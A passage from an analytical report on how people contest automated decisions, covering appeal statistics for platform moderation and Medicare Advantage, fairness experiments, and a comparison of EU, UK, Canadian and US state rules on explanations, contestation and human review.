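Users take very few disputes to out-of-court bodies. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

That percentage is probably a poor measure of the quality of the platforms' decisions, because the bodies often rule for the user without seeing the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Of these, 7,378 went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. If the defaults counted as disagreements, the figure would be 88%.

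Most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that somebody had reported and the platform had left up. When a platform had removed the user's own post, the centre overturned the decision in 52% of the cases it could review. For suspended accounts the rate was 35%, but the centre reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes it received. Platforms often said they could not find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. People who had lost a whole account were therefore the least likely to get a real review.

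Winning does not always change anything, because the dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. In one successful case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred it as Meta's rules require. The dispute began in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in the system's growth, but the low figure for Meta does not make the system look good.

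### Refusals of medical care in the United States

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they save money when they refuse to pay for treatment. For expensive care, they usually require prior authorisation, where the patient's doctor or hospital must ask for approval in advance.

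These decisions are less automated than TikTok's, but nobody can tell by how much from the published figures. The insurers' clinical staff review the requests, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. But software can influence that review. naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses artificial intelligence to examine people's care needs, according to a report by the news site STAT quoted by the Medicare Rights Center. The figures are therefore good evidence about appeals in general but weaker evidence about appeals against automated decisions.

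*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers all types of care. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed, at least in part. The HHS Office of Inspector General separately examined care after a hospital stay. Its figures appear in its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

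| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Share of all refusals overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility (short-term nursing and therapy) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, for instance after a stroke | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

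The last column is the product of the two before it. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing and only 36% for long-term hospitals. But patients appealed long-term hospital refusals twice as often, so the shares of all refusals that were overturned were much closer, at 17% for skilled nursing and 13% for long-term hospitals.

A reversal rate of 95% suggests that many patients should have had the care from the start. The rate was 97% for refusals that naviHealth issued. But KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect their public quality ratings. If an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer damages its rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it convenient to refuse many requests and approve those that are appealed. A reversal can also have an innocent cause, such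 as a doctor supplying a document on appeal that was missing from the original request.

The latest figures, for 2025, are consistent with outside review leading insurers to overturn more refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, where a failed appeal automatically goes to an independent reviewer. They overturned 47% and 43% in two other US insurance markets, where it does not. This is only a hint, because the markets differ in many other ways. The fall from 80.7% to 67% does not show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

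### What a reversal rate leaves unknown

Suppose an organisation refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and it reverses 80 of those refusals. Assume that it decides every appeal correctly, so 80 of the 100 refusals were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 80 (8%), if those 900 were all right, to 980 (98%), if they were all wrong.

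More generally, let *a* be the share of refused people who appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. The share of refusals that were wrong, *E*, then lies between two limits:

a × r ≤ E ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The distance between the limits is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the proportion of people who appeal. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the limits are 9% and 98%. Even the lower limit holds only if insurers decide appeals correctly, so it fails if they overturn correct refusals. It would be meaningless for appeals to an outside body that rules by default.

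Checking a random sample of the uncontested refusals narrows the range. If the organisation examines 90 of the 900 and finds 9 mistakes, it can estimate that about 90 of the 900 were wrong, bringing the total to about 170 of all 1,000 refusals, or 17%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between about 11% and 23%.

The US watchdog had coding experts and physicians review a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the refusals concerned care that met Medicare's rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for documents already in the file.

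The reversal rate on appeal exceeded 80% in 2019, far above the 13% error rate, so people with good cases seem to be much more likely to appeal. But patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of refusals that year, so little more than 6% of all refusals were reversed. Even if every reversal had corrected an error of the kind the audit was looking for, about half of those errors would have remained. The true share may be higher, since some appeals succeeded because of new documents and not because the first decision broke the rules.

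The same selection helps explain how TikTok can reverse 46.2% of the decisions users complain about and still report 97.6% precision for its automated moderation. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, so by this measure 2.4% of TikTok's interventions are mistakes. However, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in six months, which equals 2.8% of the 259 million moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative. The two figures may not cover exactly the same decisions, but if many users with good grounds never complained, the precision TikTok reports is probably too high.

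### Who appeals

Of the patients refused skilled nursing, 82% never appealed, though their chances of winning look excellent in hindsight. Few of them can have known the odds, and they had to decide while in hospital, where many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge. Doctors and hospitals can appeal for patients who are too ill to do so, but rejected loan applicants have no one in a similar role to appeal for them.

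Appeal rates also vary widely by organisation. KFF found that in 2024 they ranged from 1.6% of refusals at the insurer Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser also overturned the smallest share of appealed refusals, 51%, whereas Centene overturned 95.5%. Kaiser's low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean that patients have given up. Unlike most insurers, it generally runs its own hospitals, and its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

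Insurers refused 40% of skilled nursing requests from people already living in nursing homes and 11% of those from everyone else. A separate appeal rate for nursing home residents would help show whether the people insurers refuse most often are also the least able to object.

On social media, language and organised campaigns seem to affect how often people appeal. Belgium and Lithuania send the most eligible disputes per inhabitant to Appeals Centre Europe, whose forms exist in only seven languages, and campaigns by user groups helped make March 2026 its busiest month. Platforms can also stop people from appealing. According to Maynard, they imposed 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them at YouTube. YouTube also reversed the smallest share of its decisions. Its users may file more hopeless complaints than others, or YouTube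 may be rejecting valid complaints and suspending people for filing them.

None of these statistics break appeals down by income, education or disability. There are strong signs of inequality elsewhere, such as the Idaho participants who could not read their budget notices and the Los Angeles debtors, 94% of whom never answered the claim against them. Unequal use of appeals can make a system unfair even if it is equally inaccurate for every group. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 wealthy applicants and 100 poor ones. If 40 of the wealthy and 10 of the poor successfully appeal, 60 wealthy people and 90 poor people are still wrongly refused.

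### Experiments on how fair the safeguards seem

Platforms and insurers supply explanations, human involvement and a right to appeal in fixed combinations, so field data cannot separate their effects. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a high- or low-stakes loan decision and varied what participants were told about explanations, human oversight and the possibility of contesting the result. Participants then rated informational fairness (whether they had received adequate information), procedural fairness (whether the process was fair) and overall fairness.

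Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, and being able to contest the decision improved ratings of procedural fairness. Both kinds of fairness contributed to the overall rating, but the researchers found no interaction between them, so seeming procedurally fair did not help a process more when it also seemed well explained. They found no evidence that human oversight affected the ratings. With 267 people spread over several conditions, they could have missed a small effect, but oversight was evidently not the decisive feature that many lawmakers take it to be, at least for people reading about a loan. Participants' comments suggest that feelings about oversight were mixed because a human may consider someone's circumstances but may also take longer and treat similar people differently.

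*What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Lyons and colleagues, seems to contradict this result, but the study was about reviewing an automated decision that had already gone against someone, when a human offers the hope of a different answer. Participants chose between reviews that differed in the reviewer, the procedure and the time taken. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. One of their reasons was that such a review was the most likely to end in their favour. Others were dignity and the chance to have their situation properly understood.

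In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) had people write appeals against a platform's moderation decisions. None of the several forms of appeal they tested made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made participants feel more in control. Many participants also objected to the platform's inconsistency or to automated moderation itself, which an appeal about one post cannot resolve. The setting may explain why the loan experiment had different results, since people who read that they can contest a loan refusal may imagine a careful hearing, whereas social media users have learned to expect little.

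The result of a decision may matter more than any of this. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation. The explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but how fair they thought it was depended more on whether it was favourable than on the style of explanation. The paper's own survey asked Bangladeshi students about services such as ride-sharing and beauty filters. It is more recent than the loan experiment and covers a little-studied population, but it too measures how fair a system seems, and it does not replicate the comparison of safeguards.

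A process can seem fair without correcting any errors. If merely mentioning a right to contest raises fairness ratings, a lender could benefit from offering appeals it never seriously considers. Metikoš has a similar fear about soothing explanations. Conversely, a favourable decision can leave users frustrated. Every week, users write to Appeals Centre Europe because their accounts are still suspended, although the centre formally decided in their favour.

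### The missing test

None of these experiments tests whether better explanations lead to more successful challenges. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Yurrita criticised most research for treating explanations as an end in themselves and called for studying them in relation to the right to contest. Two years later, Schmude and colleagues still described the intersection of explanation and contestation mechanisms as underexplored.

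A platform could run the missing test by sending a brief notice to one random group of users and a detailed explanation to another. Reviewers who did not know which notice a user had received would decide the appeals, and auditors would check a random sample of the uncontested decisions. The researchers would have to count corrected errors as well as the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and the platform wrongly removed posts by 100 of them.

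| | Brief notice | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appeal | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong removals reversed | 30 | 60 |
| Success rate of appeals | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong removals left standing | 70 | 40 |

The detailed explanation doubles the number of corrected errors, but it also encourages people with weaker cases to appeal, so the success rate falls. A platform that judged its notices by the success rate would go back to the brief explanation.

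## How laws join the safeguards and where they separate them

The law that covers an affected person's case determines whether she gets reasons, a chance to contest the decision and a human who can change it. Some laws provide all three. Others provide an explanation without a right to contest, or withdraw every safeguard once an employee takes a meaningful part in the decision. In the EU, at least two sets of rules already cover the nurse's refused loan, and a third should start to apply in December 2027.

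### Nine sets of rules

The table covers nine sets of rules as of December 2026. Its last column shows whether the affected person can count on a human with the power to change the outcome.

| Rules and status | What triggers them | Notice | Reasons | Right to contest | Human with power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force, with changes under negotiation | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, if the decision relies on contract or consent | Yes, on the same condition |
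| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system, for instance in hiring or lending | Yes | Yes, on request | No | Somebody must oversee the system, but the person cannot demand a review |
| EU Platform Work Directive, national laws due by 2 December 2026 | An automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | Yes | Yes, in writing for serious decisions | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | Yes, and only a human may suspend or close an account |
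| EU Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, applicable since 20 November 2026 | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | Yes, with the refusal | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes, on request |
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | A platform restricts a user's content or account, with or without automation | Yes | Yes, with the decision | Yes | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints |
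| UK Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force | A federal institution uses a system to make or help make an administrative decision | Yes | Yes, in more detail where the impact is greater | Only through existing appeals | Before the decision, at the two highest impact levels |
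| California's rules, duties from 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Yes, before use | Yes, on request | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Colorado's act, from 1 January 2027 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Yes | Yes, after an adverse outcome | Yes, by correcting data and requesting a review | Yes |

The Consumer Credit Directive fits the nurse's case best. It defines human intervention as three connected rights: to get a clear explanation of the credit check, to give her own view, and to have the lender review both the check and the refusal. The lender must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. All of this applies even if a loan officer took part, because the credit check only has to "involve" automated processing.

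The Platform Work Directive goes further for drivers and couriers. A platform that closes a worker's account must send written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can talk to a contact person with authority to deal with the case. If a review finds that the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off, so one successful challenge can protect other workers. The directive would have given much stronger rights to the drivers whose suspensions led to Uber's fine.

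Canada's directive binds only federal institutions, so it does not cover decisions by Canadian banks. Institutions rate each system at one of four impact levels. A general explanation on a website can be enough at the lowest level, while a human must make the final decision at the two highest. The directive requires institutions to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it creates no new appeal, so a good explanation does not improve a benefit programme's poor appeals procedure.

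### An explanation without a right to contest

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision but no right to have anyone reconsider it. The article covers decisions that an employer, lender or public authority bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

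*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) compares the wording of the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR requires information about "the logic involved", whereas Article 86 of the AI Act requires the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose an employer's software ranks a woman 40th out of 200 job applicants, and a manager interviews the first ten. A letter saying this would describe the system's role correctly without telling her why she came 40th. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" include the reasons for such a ranking.

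Douglas doubts that such explanations can serve their purpose if the model is complex, and would restrict full automation to interpretable models. This restriction would not help this applicant, because a manager took part in her rejection.

Suppose she does get a good explanation, and it shows that the software overlooked her diploma. She could contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the software had rejected her by itself, but not if the manager had really weighed her application. The AI Act does not oblige the employer to answer her objection. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act but does not decide who gets an interview. She can also sue if she suspects discrimination, but overlooking a diploma is not discrimination in itself.

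According to recital 171 of the act, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so legislators assumed that other laws provide those rights. People refused a welfare benefit usually have them, because administrative law provides an appeal, but applicants rejected by a private employer often have no comparable right. California's rules can also leave job applicants without an appeal. A business there must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. For certain hiring decisions, it can avoid both duties if its technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

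Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the overseers do not have to hear from the affected person, so they may never learn facts that only that person knows.

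Careful oversight can even take a right away from an applicant. If the overseer weighs each application individually, the decisions are no longer solely automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. Monitoring only the system's general performance would not have this effect.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament approved the change in June (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including those for recruitment and creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*.

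It is less clear when people can first rely on Article 86. The Commission drafted the postponement for the sections that define high-risk systems and set the duties of developers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a rejected job applicant could argue that it already applies. The employer would reply that a right concerning high-risk systems cannot apply before the definition of those systems takes effect.

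Recruitment will get attention sooner under the GDPR, because Europe's data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on it for 2027. They could ask employers how often recruiters depart from the software's ranking, to find out which applicants can already contest their rejection.

### A right to contest without individual reasons

British law has the opposite weakness. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the new articles permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless the decisions involve special categories of data such as health or ethnicity. The decision-maker must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The articles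 do not expressly require the information to include the reasons for the decision.

A British applicant can still seek reasons by asking for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as giving a right to an explanation. But British courts do not have to follow that 2025 judgment. If they read the phrase more narrowly, she might be able to write to a human reviewer but have only a general description of the scoring system to work from. She could still correct her file or point out a fact the lender ignored, but would struggle to show that the lender had misapplied its rule.

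UK law protects more people than the GDPR in one respect. Its safeguards cover every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers only decisions based on contract or consent. A person whose benefit an EU member state stops automatically therefore depends on the safeguards in that state's own law.

### The token human

Safeguards that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a human. Suppose the nurse's lender refuses 3,000 applicants a month. If an officer spends 20 seconds approving each refusal, the work takes less than 17 hours and costs about €500 at €30 an hour. If 5% of the applicants contested their refusals and each proper review took half an hour, the reviews would take 75 hours and cost €2,250. The lender could therefore save money by having an officer briefly approve every refusal instead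 of carefully reviewing the contested ones.

Rijo quotes the data protection authorities' guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The Amsterdam appeal court applied the same idea to Uber's fraud team.

It is difficult for an applicant to prove that the officer did nothing. The nurse receives a letter saying that "our credit team" has refused her application. She asks for an explanation under the GDPR, and the lender replies that she is not entitled to one because an officer made the decision. To disprove this, she would have to know how long he spent on her file, what he could see, and how often he departs from the score. The lender holds all these records, so she cannot show that she is entitled to an explanation unless the lender first explains how it decided.

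The rule also removes safeguards when nobody acts in bad faith. The driver whom Uber interviewed before closing his account lost his claim to information about the software because a human had probably intervened. Legislators drew the line there because they feared decisions in which nobody exercised judgement. A genuine human decision addresses that concern, but it supplies only one of the three safeguards, human intervention. The person still does not know what the software contributed and has no right to ask for a review.

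Lawmakers have tried to fix this in two ways. Under California's rules, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Britain requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement. Such definitions make token involvement easier to recognise, but someone still has to find out what the human did. People whose cases an officer genuinely weighed still get no safeguards under these rules.

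The Platform Work and Consumer Credit Directives, Canada's directive and Colorado's act avoid the problem by also covering decisions that an automated system supports or influences. The Digital Services Act's safeguards do not depend on automation, so a user has the same rights whether a program or an employee removed her post. Platforms must say whether they used automated means, and may not decide a user's complaint by automation alone.

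### The SCHUFA judgment

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, and applicants can lose the safeguards this way too. The bureau can argue that it only supplies information and decides nothing, while the lender can argue that its own employee makes the decision and that it cannot explain a score someone else calculated.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information from SCHUFA, the largest German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be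 an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case when the score was low. The CJEU was concerned that the person would otherwise have no one to ask for an explanation. The credit bureau would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not have the information.

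The judgment brings credit bureaus under Article 22, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later clarified what they must explain. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied that ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

But the two companies still hold different powers. The bureau's staff can delete the nurse's false telephone bill and recalculate her score, but they cannot grant her the loan. The lender's staff can grant it but may be unable to explain why the score was low. The nurse may have to win first against the bureau and then against the lender, because the judgment does not oblige the lender to reopen her application.

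She may also be unable to tell whether the lender relied strongly on the score. If it refused 970 of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below its cutoff, the score very probably determined the outcome, though officers might have refused many of them anyway. If it refused 600, something else evidently mattered too. The CJEU didn't set a percentage that counts as strong reliance. A regulator could ask a lender for these figures, but a single applicant would be unlikely to get them without a lawsuit.

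SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers considered its score important but not usually decisive by itself. If that is true of a particular lender, the score may not count as a decision. If it doesn't, and the lender's officer really weighs the case, neither company has to provide Article 22's safeguards. The judgment therefore shifts the question of whether Article 22 applies from the officer's role to the weight of the score.

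SCHUFA later announced a simpler score, which combines 12 criteria into a number between 100 and 999. The CJEU had not ordered this change, since it had ruled only on the legal status of scores. An applicant can look up her points for each criterion, compare the entries with her own records and redo the addition, which helps with two of the grounds for a challenge. The points do not show why a criterion predicts repayment, or how a lender that also uses its own model combines it with the score.

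The next table applies these rules to different ways of refusing the nurse's loan.

| How the lender refuses the loan | Article 22 of the GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A program refuses it without any employee | Applies | Applies |
| An officer approves the refusal without reading the file | Applies, if the nurse can show what the officer did | Applies |
| An officer follows a bureau's score in almost every case | Applies to the bureau | Applies to the lender |
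| An officer weighs a score against other facts | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| An officer decides from paper payslips, without any automated processing | Does not apply | These safeguards do not apply |

The directive's rule is easier to use because the nurse does not have to investigate the officer. But it covers only consumer credit, so a tenant whom a landlord rejects because of the same score still depends on Article 22.

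### Colorado's broader trigger

Colorado is trying a similar approach in several areas, including employment, housing and health care. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed an act that replaces a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The new act covers technology that organisations use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, and Byte Back (2026) describes it as a narrower framework centred on transparency and disclosure. The act will also let people correct inaccurate personal data that the technology used.

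The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before then. The office filed a draft on 11 August and invited comments until 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft would require organisations to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and the specific part the system played. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that general statements about "internal policies" would not be enough. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, adds that the draft strengthens the reviewer's independence and authority to override the result.

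The draft thus joins all three safeguards, but how well they work together will depend on how specific the reasons are. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the interim draft of 6 October, Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an employer that tells a rejected applicant it considered "employment information". That phrase names a type of data but gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer wrote that its records showed four months of relevant experience and that it required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it inferred from her experience.

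Thornhill also asks Colorado to distinguish what produced the system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. In the nurse's case, the telephone bill produced the 12% estimate, while the lender refused the loan because its managers had set the limit at 10%. An explanation that gave only one of these would hide a possible ground for a challenge. Thornhill's other proposals include contemporaneous records of what a human decision-maker actually considered, and protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. Such records would let an outsider recognise a token human, but the comment presents these proposals as safeguards that the act does not already require.

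"Materially influence" is itself a threshold, and organisations will dispute what it means. A score has probably not influenced an officer who makes up her mind before opening it, but it may have influenced one who uses it to decide which applications to read first, even if she never looks at it again. But an organisation cannot escape the act by adding a person who agrees with the system, because the system would still have influenced the outcome.

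### Changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026) objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would stay the same, so the immediate effect might be small, but courts may interpret a permission more broadly than an exception to a ban.

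The Commission also wants to clarify the contract exception, which covers only automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A lender could always hire more people to assess applications, so a strict court might hold that automation is never necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could automate the decision even if a human could have made it.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have accepted part of this. EDRi welcomed a first draft that seemed to leave Article 22 alone, but the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May 2026, rewrites it. The later draft restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest. It moves the clarification about contracts to a recital, which adds that when several automated methods are equally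 effective, an organisation should choose the least intrusive one.

The May draft does not add explanation to the safeguards in Article 22. People would still have to get the reasons for a decision through an access request under Article 15, so changes to access requests also affect their ability to contest decisions. In the same package, the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request or charge for it if the person abused her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. A lender might then have refused the nurse's request by saying that she wanted evidence for a loan dispute, not to protect her data.

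The Council's draft removes that phrase and allows an organisation to refuse a request as abusive only if it demonstrates that the requester had an abusive intention. But one example in its recital is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company might try to use these words against someone collecting evidence for a lawsuit. She could answer that, according to the CJEU, the main purpose of information about automated decisions is to enable people to contest them.

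The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February. The institutions can negotiate the final text only after that.

### The case for narrower duties

Supporters of lighter rules begin with cost. NautaDutilh cites the Commission's estimate that the Digital Omnibus could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and public administrations another €1 billion. These figures cover the whole package, including cookies and the reporting of security incidents, so they do not show what the safeguards for automated decisions cost. The argument is still serious for small decisions. A lender that earns €10 on a €300 loan would lose money if the law required it to pay an employee €15 to assess every application,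 and it might stop offering such loans.

Many supporters also want clearer rules. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers the Commission's sentence about contracts its most useful clarification of Article 22, and regrets that it remains only in a recital. He also objects that the Council's May draft leaves the criteria for Article 22 decisions to the European Data Protection Board, whose broad interpretations, he argues, made reform necessary. The board's guidelines are not binding, so courts generally do not review them, and a company that disagrees with them has few ways to get them corrected. A lender that cannot predict whether a regulator will accept an automated system may choose not to build one.

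Colorado's experience partly supports the worry about costs. Its legislature replaced the 2024 law with a narrower one, but the law firm Seyfarth warns in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the proposed rules create more work than the statutes suggest. Specific reasons and independent reviewers are expensive for the organisation, but they also make the right to a review worth having.

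One argument against strict duties is that they discourage companies from developing better systems, including ones that might treat people more fairly than human staff do. Barczentewicz contrasts the EU with Britain, whose data protection regulator has a statutory duty to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime. Britain's rules permitting automated decisions follow the same approach, and they show that a legislature can make automation easier without abolishing the right to contest.

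Companies defend their scoring methods as trade secrets because a competitor could copy a model that cost millions to develop. They also fear that people who know what counts will manipulate the data they provide. Legislators have accepted both concerns to some extent. California lets a business withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud. The AI Act does not classify systems for detecting financial fraud as high-risk credit scoring, so a customer whom a bank wrongly suspects of fraud may have no claim under Article 86. That customer has a great deal to lose. She could often clear herself if she knew which payment looked suspicious, and the bank could tell her without revealing its model.

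These arguments justify narrower duties more strongly for some decisions than for others. A lender could reasonably owe less to a customer it refuses a €300 loan than to one it refuses a mortgage. Cost is a good reason not to assign an employee to every case, but a weaker reason to withhold explanations, which a computer can send automatically, or to refuse to hear the few people who object. None of the arguments supports a rule that the lender owes the nurse less because an officer spent 20 seconds on her file.

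## How to arrange the safeguards into one procedure

An organisation may offer an explanation, an appeal and a human reviewer without making clear how an affected person gets from one to the next. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a sequence that Lyons and colleagues proposed. After the system decides, the organisation tells the person about the decision and her right to contest it, explains the decision, and gives her a way to object. Her objection starts a review. She also needs an answer and somewhere to take her case if that answer is wrong, and any fault that affects other people needs to be fixed. The table adds these steps to the sequence, using the nurse's refused loan as an example.

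| Step | What it takes from the step before | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice with specific reasons | The lender's stored record of the decision | The nurse does not know what to dispute, or that she can |
| 2. Access to the data used | The reason, which tells her which entry to look for | She knows that a debt counted against her, but not which one |
| 3. Objection and evidence | The entry, with its source and date | She can only say that the refusal is unfair |
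| 4. Reviewer with authority | Her objection and the telephone company's letter | The reviewer reads the same false file as the model, or believes her and can do nothing |
| 5. Reasoned reply | The reviewer's finding on each objection | She cannot tell whether anyone read her letter |
| 6. Outside appeal | The reply and the complete record | The lender has the last word on its own mistake |
| 7. Correction of the system | The cause of each reversal | The same fault leads to the next wrong refusal |

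### From the notice to the correction

Landau and colleagues recommend that a notice explain how the organisation reached the decision and what people must present to contest it. The lender could write that its records show an unpaid telephone bill, and that a letter from the telephone company would settle whether the bill is hers. Without this guidance, people may give up. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), 245 users in a survey by Myers West chose not to appeal, and some said they did not know how or expected no response.

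People may miss the reason for a decision even when it is stated clearly. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for people appealing a ban from a Reddit community. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the appeal form said they did not know why they had been banned, although the ban message had stated the reason. The researchers then made users copy the reason into the form before answering anything else. A lender could display the reason at the top of its own appeal form and ask whether the applicant disputes the fact, the rule or both.

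Access to the data lets the affected person check the information in the notice. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it or test alternatives. The paper also analyses 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers won 1 of 11 cases without access to evidence. With partial access, they won 56 of the 58 resolved cases in areas where no legal immunity protected the other side. Access probably does not explain the whole difference, because judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong, and 11 cases is a very small sample. But hardly any other figures link what challengers could see to whether they won.

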